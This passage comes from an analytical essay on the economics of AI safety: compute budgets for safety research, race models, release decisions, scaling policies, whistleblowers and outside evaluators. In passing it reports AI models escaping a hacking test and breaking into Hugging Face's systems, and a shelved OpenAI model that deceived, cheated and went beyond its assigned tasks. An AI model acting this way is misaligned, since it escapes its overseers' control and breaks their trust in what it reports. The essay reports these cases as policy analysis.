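IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that the 6% excludes research that makes models both safer and more capable, as well as the compute that runs safety classifiers, so Anthropic considers it a conservative estimate. The figure covers a single week, and Anthropic measured it itself. The company calls the method a prototype and, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, says that it plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures. The two news reports disagree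 about what a second figure, 12%, measures. IT之家 gives it as safety's share of the research that AI systems carried out, whereas EconoTimes gives it as those systems' share of all research compute.

Anthropic adds that safety research often needs less compute than training a frontier model, so safety's share of compute understates the effort spent on it. In a hypothetical company where 20 safety researchers use 100 chips each and 80 other researchers use 400 each, safety has 20% of the researchers but only 5.9% of the compute.

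The argument is sound but incomplete, because researchers who expect a refusal will also plan projects that need less computing power. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage at OpenAI had held back the Superalignment team's more ambitious ideas. The number of requests that managers turned down would be better evidence of whether 6% is enough than the percentage itself.

The two companies' percentages also can't be compared directly, because OpenAI promised a fifth of all the compute it had, while Anthropic's 6% is a share of research compute alone. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) calculates from Anthropic's accounts that serving paying customers accounted for at most 27–38% of its compute spending. If all the rest went to research, safety got about 4% of the total.

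Six percent of the $9.7 billion that Anthropic spent on developing future models in the first half of 2026 is still about $580 million. You puts Anthropic's entire compute bill for 2023 at $433 million. Safety research at Anthropic may therefore now use more compute in six months than the whole company bought in 2023, the year OpenAI made its pledge.

OpenAI's nearest equivalent from 2026 is a figure for monitoring. In August, OpenAI said that a new system for monitoring its riskiest work adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers, and that it would not bill customers for this, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). Monitoring is therefore about one-sixth of the total compute cost of that work (0.2/1.2), but its share of all OpenAI's compute depends on how much work the system covers.

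The timing is better evidence about incentives than the amount. In July, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites that incident, along with early evidence that an upcoming model might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI put more compute into safety and paused some training after a public failure that affected another company, whereas the Superalignment team had been working on a danger that nobody had yet seen.

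### What companies publish

A company's published papers give a partial picture of which problems it works on, which compute figures don't show. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, collected the papers on preventing large-scale misuse and accidents that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Its study, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorts 61 papers by approach, and another version has 80. Both counts average less than one paper per company per month.

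Because companies keep some research secret, the institute also considered their incentives to pursue each approach. It identified three areas with few or no papers and little prospect of stronger incentives: building deliberately misaligned models to study them, preventing harm when many AI systems interact, and designing systems to be safe from the outset, none of which makes the current product easier to sell.

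In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) covered a wider range of topics. Of 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, they found 1,178 (12%) on safety and reliability. They compared the research of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with that of six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on pre-release work (aligning models with their developers' intentions and testing them) and paid less attention than before to problems that appear in use, such as bias. Strauss and colleagues also found large gaps in research on healthcare, finance, misinformation, persuasive and addictive features, hallucinations and copyright.

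Commercial value explains part of this pattern. Alignment makes a model follow instructions, which customers pay for, and a company needs tests before it can release anything. But commercial value can't explain the gap on hallucinations, since companies lose business customers when their models make up facts. Companies may research hallucinations but keep the results private because they are valuable.

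Legal risk is the more likely obstacle to research on copyright and addictive features. A paper showing that a chatbot keeps people talking against their interests would help the states suing OpenAI, as Meta's internal research helped the states that sued Meta. A company therefore has a reason to avoid such research even if it is cheap. The evidence supports the broader claim that companies publish most where the research helps the product and the results are safe to disclose. However, neither study measured spending, and a paper may represent a week's work or a year's.

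### How much would be worth spending

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) cites a 2025 estimate by the economist Charles Jones that it would be worth it for society to spend at least 1% of GDP a year to avert catastrophic risk from AI.

The reasoning is the same as for a seat belt. A person with income *y* spends *x* on reducing the chance δ(x) of a catastrophe and consumes the rest. She chooses *x* to maximise

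u(y − x) + β(1 − δ(x))V

where *u* is the satisfaction she gets from consumption, V is the value of her life afterwards, and β discounts the future. The best *x* is the point where one more dollar buys exactly one dollar's worth of survival:

−δ′(x) × βV / u′(y − x) = 1

The fraction βV/u′ is the value of staying alive, measured in dollars. American government agencies use roughly $10 million or more when they evaluate safety rules.

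Suppose, with invented numbers, that income is $90,000 a head, staying alive is worth $10 million, and the risk of a catastrophe this year is 0.1%. Removing the whole risk would be worth $10,000 a head, or 11% of income. But research may be able to remove only a fraction φ of the risk, with diminishing returns, so that spending *k* dollars a head removes 63% of that removable risk. The best amount to spend per head is then *k* × ln(10,000φ/*k*), or nothing if that is negative.

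| Fraction of the risk that research can remove | Cost of removing 63% of it, per head | Best yearly spending per head | Share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500 | $1,151 | 1.3% |
| 50% | $2,000 | $1,833 | 2.0% |
| 50% | $5,000 | nothing | 0% |
| 10% | $500 | $347 | 0.4% |
| 10% | $2,000 | nothing | 0% |

A large risk justifies a large budget only if the spending reduces that risk. A sceptic can accept every number about the danger and still conclude that spending should be zero, because nobody has good data on how much risk a billion dollars of research removes. However, the example counts only people alive today, and valuing future generations as well would justify spending more.

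*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a higher figure. It finds that a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid existential risk, even if the risk were only 1%, which it uses to represent the low estimates of sceptics like the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Its baseline assumes AI raises economic growth to 30% a year, so a catastrophe would destroy a very rich future. However, the 10% figure also assumes that the payment removes the danger completely, so the right budget for research that may fail could be much smaller.

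One percent of US GDP is about $300 billion a year. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on all its compute. Jones's figure is therefore far more than a developer could spend by reallocating its own chips, and is little help in deciding how to divide them.

### Taking compute from customers or from capability research

In Gan's model, a developer splits its compute between serving customers, safety research and capability research, which aims to build stronger models. A regulator wants to reduce the chance that people permanently lose control of AI, and has to decide whether extra compute for safety should come from customers or from capability research. The model covers the period from AI that can automate programming to AI that outperforms the best human experts.

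| Baseline assumption | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the period at full speed | 18 months | Example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | Same example; Gan also tries 25% |
| Chance after a 12-month pause at the start | 40% | Same example, as Gan interprets it |
| Growth of compute | Doubles every 6 months | Illustrative, close to Anthropic's recent growth in spending |
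| Compute for capability research, safety and customers | 50%, 5%, 45% | Assumed |
| Safety learning that needs no dedicated compute | Half of learning at the 5% share | Assumed |
| Danger after the period ends | None | Assumed |

Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge S, which multiplies all later danger by e^(−S). With a safety share *s*, knowledge grows at

½ + ½√(s / 5%)

times its normal rate. Doubling the share to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

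If the extra compute for safety research is taken from customers, the regulator lets them lose 11.5% of the value of their services over the period. Because that value rises with the square root of their compute, their share of compute can fall from 45% to 45% × 0.885², or 35.2%. Safety research then gets 14.8% of compute instead of 5%, and produces knowledge 36% faster. Gan finds that giving safety research more of this compute early works even better, because knowledge gained early reduces the risk from then on. With that timing, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%.

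If H is the total hazard over the period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). When that probability falls from 75% to 51%, H falls from 1.39 to 0.71, or by about half. The same proportional cut in H would lower a 25% probability to 14%.

Taking compute from capability research instead also slows the arrival of dangerous models, which gives safety knowledge more time to grow but prolongs exposure to the models that already exist. It delays the better services that customers would get at the end, including any chips that capability research no longer needs. Because compute keeps growing, halving capability research's share only extends the 18 months to about 22.

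Gan compares how much danger each source of compute for safety research removes per unit of service that customers lose. Customer compute removes 0.084. Compute from capability research removes 0.062 if customers can use all the freed chips afterwards, and 0.111 if they can use none of them. The break-even point comes when customers would get 63.5% of compute after the period ends. Above that share, delay takes so much service from customers that the compute should come from them, while below it capability research should give up compute too.

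In the baseline, the source of the compute matters less than the total. The best rule Gan tested also cuts capability research, and it improves on the 51% by less than one percentage point. However, a developer that already devotes more than 64% of its compute to capability research should cut that first, because taking a percentage point from a large share causes little delay. Gan estimates that at least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers, and concludes that capability research is the better source there. But that 73% includes safety research and other internal uses, so the share for capability research alone may be closer to the 64% threshold.

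The 51% depends heavily on Gan's assumption that safety research works well. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. Gan describes the figures as the consequences of a scenario, not as estimates.

The model also describes what a regulator would want and leaves out the developer's incentives. A company loses revenue when it takes compute from customers, and it gives competitors an advantage when it takes compute from capability research. Other people would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe, so a profit-seeking developer could accept every number in the model and still leave safety research at 5% of its compute.

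### Minimum shares of compute

A law could require AI companies to devote a minimum share of their compute to safety research. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project has proposed minimum shares of compute for customers and for transparent safety research, and that Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Unlike a voluntary pledge, a minimum that applied to every leading developer would prevent any of them from gaining a lead by ignoring safety. Compute is also easier to check than a company's intentions. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports that Anthropic called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

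*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company's split of computing power between capability work and everything else might be checked. The company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it, on which model and with what data. AI systems and human reviewers would then sort the jobs into the two categories. Perhaps every two weeks, the company would publish each category's share, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects classed as non-capability work. An outside auditor would verify the result.

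The hard part of requiring a minimum share of computing power for safety research is deciding which work counts. Dean and Larsen would count any work that makes models more capable as capability research, even if it also makes them safer. A company subject to the minimum would want to count work that does both as safety research. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably could then qualify, and a definition that generous might triple the company's safety share without changing what anyone does.

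Dean and Larsen warn that their basic method could not withstand a company determined to cheat, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. That is accurate enough for the slowdown they have in mind, which in their illustration cuts capability research from 66% of compute to 20%, but much too coarse for enforcing a minimum share of compute for safety research. If the error is six percentage points, it is larger than Anthropic's whole safety share.

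Even if companies reported their figures honestly, the figures would measure only quantity. A manager who has to use 15% of the chips for safety can comply most easily by running whatever experiments use the most compute, however dull they are. This is the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described. The law would reward chip-hours because they can be counted, and useful findings would still depend on whether the company wanted them.

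### Tax credits and outside money

A tax credit makes safety research cheaper without setting how much a company must do. ARI's *AI Security Tax Incentive* proposes that the US government refund 25% of qualifying spending through the tax system for ten years. Companies would have to publish their findings, with exceptions for security, and keep a public policy on how they manage risk. The publication rule is the best part of the plan because it turns research that a company might have kept secret into a public good.

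The invented product from earlier, whose accident would do $100 million of harm, shows what a 25% credit on all safety spending could achieve. The best safety budget was about $3.5 million. A company that bears a share *a* of the harm now stops when its last dollar saves it 75 cents, so it spends

5 ln(2a / 0.75)

million dollars. If it bears 60% of the harm, its budget rises from $0.9 million to $2.35 million. If it bears less than 37.5%, it still spends nothing. A credit strengthens an incentive that already exists, so it does least for the research a company has least reason to fund.

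ARI tries to avoid paying for work that companies would do anyway by requiring spending to exceed the previous year's. If only the excess earns the credit, the rule can reward fluctuating spending more than a lasting increase. A company that permanently raises its annual safety budget from $600 million to $700 million collects $25 million once, although the increase costs it $1 billion over ten years. A company that alternates its budget between $500 million and $700 million collects $50 million every second year while its average stays at $600 million.

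The rule also fails when the whole industry is growing. Anthropic's compute spending roughly quadruples each year. If a company's safety budget grew from $1 billion to $4 billion only because the rest of its spending also quadrupled, it would receive a $750 million credit without giving safety a larger share. Tying the credit to safety's share of compute would fix that, but would bring back the problem of deciding what counts as safety. ARI's list of eight qualifying areas includes data privacy and human-AI collaboration, so companies could relabel a lot of other work as safety research.

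Foundation and government money faces a similar objection, since it may replace what companies would have spent. Suppose the company bearing 60% of the harm would spend $0.9 million on research without a credit. If a foundation pays for $0.5 million of that research, the company cuts its own budget to $0.4 million, and the foundation has saved it money without making anyone safer. If the foundation pays $2 million, the company spends nothing, and total research rises by only $1.1 million.

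How often this displacement happens is unknown. It should be rare when companies have little reason to do the research themselves, as with the three neglected areas in the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's mapping or studies of addictive chatbots. Outside research can increase company spending if it reveals a danger that customers and regulators then ask about. Displacement is most likely for work that improves the next release, such as better training against harmful replies, which a developer would probably have paid for within months.

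Gan notes that Jones ends his paper by asking whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, should pay for safety research. Such a tax would raise more as developers bought more chips, so the funding would grow with the industry, whereas a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 compute is a fixed amount. Whoever spent the money would still have to choose projects the companies would not have funded themselves, and would need the companies' permission to study their most capable models before release.

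## Release decisions under competition

After training a model, a company has to decide how long to test it and whether to release it. Every week of testing gives competitors time to catch up or move ahead, so a company may release a model it would have held back if it had no competitors.

### A race to build the first powerful AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models competitive pressure as a race between *n* AI developers. Each has a capability *c*, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The developer with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each developer values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a competitor's success at 1 − *e*. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a developer minds losing. If *e* is 1, the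 developer considers a competitor's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two developers with µ = 1 and *e* = 1, neither of which knows how capable either of them is. If both choose full safety, each has a 50% chance of winning and there is no disaster. But a developer that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about one percentage point, which is worth 0.01 to it. The extra danger costs it only 0.005, because it has just a 50% chance of being the winner whose AI might fail. So it cuts safety, and so does the other. As safety falls, winning becomes less valuable, and they stop when the gain no longer exceeds the cost:

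s = µ / (en)

Here *s* is 0.5. Each developer still has a 50% chance of winning, but the chance of disaster has gone from zero to 50%. With five developers, *s* is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. A developer with more competitors is less likely to win, so its own recklessness is less likely to matter to it, while cutting safety improves its chances of winning by as much as before.

Knowing more about each other's progress can also increase the danger. If everyone's capability is public, the leader only has to be careful enough that the runner-up won't gamble to overtake it. The leader sets its safety level at its lead divided by *e*, so with *e* = 1, a leader 0.1 ahead accepts a 90% chance of disaster. If each developer knows only its own capability, the weaker ones take bigger risks. The table applies the paper's formulas to a few cases. A higher µ means skill matters more and skipping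 precautions matters less.

| µ | Enmity *e* | Developers | Disaster if nobody knows any capability | If each knows its own | If everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When enmity is low, however, making everything public can be safer than letting each developer know only its own capability. More competitors can also reduce the danger when skill matters a great deal and each developer knows only its own capability, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong developer that doesn't need to take risks. With µ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two developers to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%.

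These results depend on strong assumptions. One winner takes everything, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, and every reduction in safety speeds up development. The developers face no customers or courts, and they choose only once, so they can't learn from earlier mistakes. These assumptions may fit a final race to a far more powerful AI, but they fit ordinary releases badly, since a company that sells a faulty model wants the same customers to buy the next one. The results do show that a race can be dangerous even without the usual externality, because each developer cuts safety despite counting the disaster as a loss to itself.

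*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is in a developer's interest, arguing that supporters of racing overestimate the prize and underestimate the risks to the racer, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. If that is right, a developer that understood its position would slow down without any agreement. But people may not reason that way under pressure. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants based their choices on what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. Participants in an experiment have far less to lose than a real company, but the result agrees with the model's prediction that weaker developers take more risks.

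Newer theory complicates the finding about information. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two companies repeatedly choose how fast to advance. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace, because neither can tell whether the other is doing so. Ignorance of a rival's capabilities can therefore help when companies choose once and independently, but it hurts when they are trying to restrain each other.

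### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. When it revised the framework in April 2025, it added that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company would first confirm that the risks had really changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective. Fortune (2025) reports that the clause drew criticism.

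The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks. Suppose five companies each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe with strong safeguards and a 3% chance with weak ones. Any one of them can say that weakening its safeguards adds only about two percentage points. If all five weaken their safeguards, the chance of at least one catastrophe rises from 4.9% (1 − 0.99⁵) to 14.1% (1 − 0.97⁵). Requiring a public admission is a better protection, because a company that announces it is lowering its standards risks its reputation.

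Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership makes the final decision on safety recommendations, with oversight from a board committee. The people who approve a release are therefore also responsible for revenue and for keeping up with competitors.

The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that OpenAI revised the framework after reports that it had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI was also automating more of its tests, so the shorter reviews were not necessarily worse. But automated tests find only what they are designed to look for, which is how the flattering ChatGPT update got through in the same month as the revision.

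### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra early in September 2026 and two more models, Sol and Luna, a couple of weeks later. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), it planned to follow them in October with GPT-6.1 Astra, which was expected to be much better at working without human help. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it would not release the model.

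OpenAI shelved a new AI model that Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and would go beyond its assigned task without checking back for instructions.

The delay is evidence against the simplest version of the race model, in which OpenAI would have released the model to stay ahead. But going without the product for some weeks probably did OpenAI little harm. It already had GPT-6 Astra on sale, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second overall, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

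The defects also made the model harder to sell, because a business that lets an AI model work unsupervised needs to know that it will report honestly and stay within its instructions. OpenAI had further reason to be careful after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, since a similar act by a released model could have exposed the company to lawsuits. The decision shows that OpenAI will delay a model that is dangerous to its users. A better test of the company's willingness to lose money for safety would be a model that customers liked and that endangered only other people.

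### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies later adopted similar frameworks. The policy required safeguards to be in place before Anthropic trained or deployed models with dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still called this a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection. On 24 February 2026, the company replaced it with a complete rewrite, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

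| | May 2025 version | February 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Use equally strong interim measures, or else withdraw the model and pause training of similar ones | No general promise to pause |
| If a competitor is careless | Anthropic may lower its own requirements, but must acknowledge the risk and press the US government to act | Anthropic makes no promise to meet its stricter recommendations alone |
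| Protection of models against theft by foreign states | Required once AI can dramatically speed up AI research | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Public reporting | Summaries of tests and safeguards for new models | A report on overall risk every three to six months, plus public safety goals |

The old promise was never absolute. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", and the second version extended this exception to any case where a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the exception was in a footnote and that Anthropic did not correct people who thought the pause was binding. They also note that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in use.

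Under the new policy, Anthropic promises a delay in two situations. In the first, it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that its catastrophic risks are under control. Anthropic has promised no delay if it is level with a careless competitor, which is when the race model predicts the most danger. The first promise also ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, much as the leader in the race model becomes less careful when the runner-up gets close.

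Anthropic has since softened this a little. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. That is a statement of intent, so outsiders would struggle to show that Anthropic had broken it.

### Why Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not make a strong case that they were safe, but the results did not prove they were dangerous. By the time longer laboratory studies were finished, stronger models were available. Governments had moved slowly, and no single company could provide some of the safeguards Anthropic might need later, such as protection against the most capable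 state hackers. Firstpost reported that the company told Business Insider the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Its main argument was that stopping alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. To test this in the race model, suppose one of the two developers in the first example promises full safety, and the other believes it. The second developer's best response is to raise its own safety from 0.5 to 0.82, since it can now compete while taking less risk. It wins two-thirds of the time, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 12%. Even the developer that made the promise is better off, because a one-third chance of winning with a safe AI is worth more to it than a one-half chance with an AI that fails half the time.

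With five developers, the promise lowers the chance of disaster only from 80% to 75%, because the other four still race each other and choose a safety level of about 0.25. The careful developer almost never wins. Anthropic's argument is therefore much stronger if the company has several reckless competitors than if it has one. The argument also assumes that a company that pauses loses its influence, although it could still publish research and press for regulation during the pause.

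Williams and Freund explain that the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. One threshold was whether a model could do all the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February, two weeks before the revision, the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do so, but admitted that this was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence. The revised policy dropped that threshold and kept a higher one. This may have been a sensible response to a vague test, but it also removed a requirement that the company was close to having to meet. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway.

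The old policy got safety work funded. Anthropic credits it with pushing the company to build better classifiers for blocking help with chemical and biological weapons, which staff had to finish before a launch could go ahead. The new goals are public but aren't hard commitments. By April Anthropic had met two of them, by starting some ambitious security projects and completing an internal report on data retention. It is easy to check that a project has started, but that is weak evidence that it will succeed, although Anthropic then set more detailed goals for the projects. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing or investment for its goals, which would have protected that work when other teams wanted the money.

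Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, expected people to be upset that the company was moving away from hard commitments. In his own account, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he stresses that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders believed Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now considered all such promises worthless. In a comment reproduced in a LessWrong discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, wrote that he would feel "pretty betrayed" if he had ever believed in the policy.

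Williams and Freund first viewed dropping the promise to pause negatively, but came to see it as the better of the realistic options. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and keeping the promise while relying on its escape clause would have given the company a reason to understate the danger it was adding. Their argument about honesty is persuasive, but the promise also made it embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards. Publishing a risk report that admits the danger and justifies the release anyway will be less embarrassing.

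### Calls to slow down together

A company that won't pause AI development alone may still support a pause that applies to everyone. In June 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro argued that the world should have the option to slow or pause development of the most advanced AI. Clark compared the situation to driving a car with no brake pedal, Quartz (2026) reports. In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published the same month, Amodei contrasted the speed of AI with the slowness of political institutions. He wants the government to require tests for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

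In late July, Amodei and more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". In it, they asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. In September, Amodei went further and called for companies to slow down together.

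OpenAI's Sam Altman had also become more cautious. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, he said companies might have to pace development while society adapts. OpenAI also paused training after the break-in, which was a greater sacrifice than signing a statement.

Critics accused the signatories of seeking regulation to protect their own companies, being naive about China, and asking the government to stop work that the companies could stop themselves. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) found merit in all of these objections. The last objection is the weakest if the race model is roughly right, since a company can sensibly refuse to stop alone and still prefer a rule that stops everyone. The charge of self-interest is harder to dismiss for Anthropic, which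 had the top-ranked model by November and would keep its lead if a pause froze everyone's progress. Its support for a rule would be more convincing if the rule let competitors catch up.

### Staff who object to a release

Managers depend on their staff to tell them when a model isn't ready, but staff have financial reasons to stay quiet. AI companies pay many employees partly in shares. If a researcher holds $3 million in shares and a delay would lower the company's value by 2%, speaking up could cost her $60,000 and may also affect her chances of promotion. Shares can also make her more careful, since she would lose far more if a disaster ruined the company. But the loss from a delay is more immediate and more likely than the loss from a disaster.

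On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gives both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the researchers had broken its rules on sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

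The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for danger, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

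Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared. A company has good reason to protect information about its models, and both accounts could be partly true. The effect on other employees depends more on what they believe OpenAI's motive was than on the motive itself. A researcher who thinks a frank conversation with an evaluator could end her career will share less, even if OpenAI only meant to enforce a reasonable rule.

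Written protections can reduce that fear. Anthropic promises not to punish staff who report breaches of its scaling policy, and lets them report anonymously. It also promises that no agreement with current or former employees will stop them from raising safety concerns in public. In February it promised to show its full risk reports to all staff with ordinary clearance. In July, citing its growth and the sensitivity of some information, it cut this to at least 200 people and gave the others a version with a few deletions. Fewer employees can now check whether the reports leave something out.

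### What outside evaluators may publish

An outside evaluator owns no shares in the company, but it needs the company's permission to see unreleased models and internal records. An evaluator that publishes harsh findings may worry that the company won't invite it back.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow deletions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. A month later, OpenAI described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) how METR and three other organisations work inside the company on agreed topics. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. A delay can matter as much as a deletion, because a warning published after a release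 cannot affect the decision to release.

Anthropic's scaling policy lets outside reviewers of its risk reports publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. The reviewers also comment on whether Anthropic's deletions from the reports were justified. Anthropic has to commission a review only when a report on a highly capable model contains significant deletions. Since April, the trust that elects most of Anthropic's board can also request a review and must approve the reviewers, which makes it harder for managers to pick friendly ones.

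METR has already used its freedom to criticise. In October it reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from models acting against their developers' intentions was low. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic had given METR closer access only days earlier, so it is too early to tell whether that access will survive several such reviews.

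### Do customers pay for caution?

Competition would improve safety if customers preferred safer models. Anthropic's business customers can easily leave, so the company has to care about faults those customers can see, such as the ones that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra.

Anthropic's success shows that a developer with a reputation for caution can sell to businesses, but those businesses may be buying because its models write code well, not because it is cautious. Demand is also weakest for safeguards that protect people other than the customer. A drug company gains nothing from a classifier that stops a stranger from making a biological weapon, and loses time whenever the classifier blocks a harmless question from its own chemists. Anthropic took account of this in its 2025 policy, under which it would choose whichever adequate interim safeguards changed its customers' experience least.

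Some customers object to the safeguards themselves. In February 2026, the same week that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, the US Defense Department moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The designation put Anthropic's government contracts at risk and might also have forced defence contractors to stop using Claude in their military work. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation under a separate law while it considered the case.

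Anthropic kept growing despite the dispute, earning about as much in the third quarter of 2026 as in the first half of the year. A company with thousands of other customers can afford to lose one very large one, but the same refusal would have done much more financial damage to a smaller developer that depended on military contracts.

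## Safety spending by model suppliers and their customers

Many businesses that buy access to an AI model train it further before offering it to the public. The company that built the model (the upstream provider) and the company that builds a product on it (the downstream firm) can therefore both pay to make the product safer, and each can hope the other will do it. Tsoy works out how they divide the work if they care only about profit.

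In one of the paper's examples, competing travel agencies use the same provider's AI model to answer customers. If the chatbot abuses a customer or gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency may lose business or pay a fine. In the main version of the paper's model, the provider loses nothing directly. It invests in safety only because the agencies will pay more for an AI model that causes them less trouble.

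### How much safety data each company buys

The provider first decides how much safety data to train its model on, such as abusive requests paired with good replies. It then negotiates a fee with each of *m* firms separately. Each firm decides how much data of its own to add, and finally the firms compete for customers.

If the provider uses *n* units of data and a firm adds *k*, the firm's cost for each unit it sells is

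a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and the fraction is the cost of accidents that more data could prevent. A higher *b* makes those accidents more expensive, and a higher β makes them decline faster as data accumulates. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data suits a travel agency less well than the agency's own. If ρ is 0.5, 25 units from the provider are worth as much to a firm as 5 of its own. But unlike a firm's own data, which helps only that firm, the provider's data helps every firm.

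The sum k + n^ρ is the final safety level. A firm adds data until the last unit saves only as much as it costs. If *A* is the profit a firm loses when its unit cost rises by one, and λ is the price of a unit of data, that happens when

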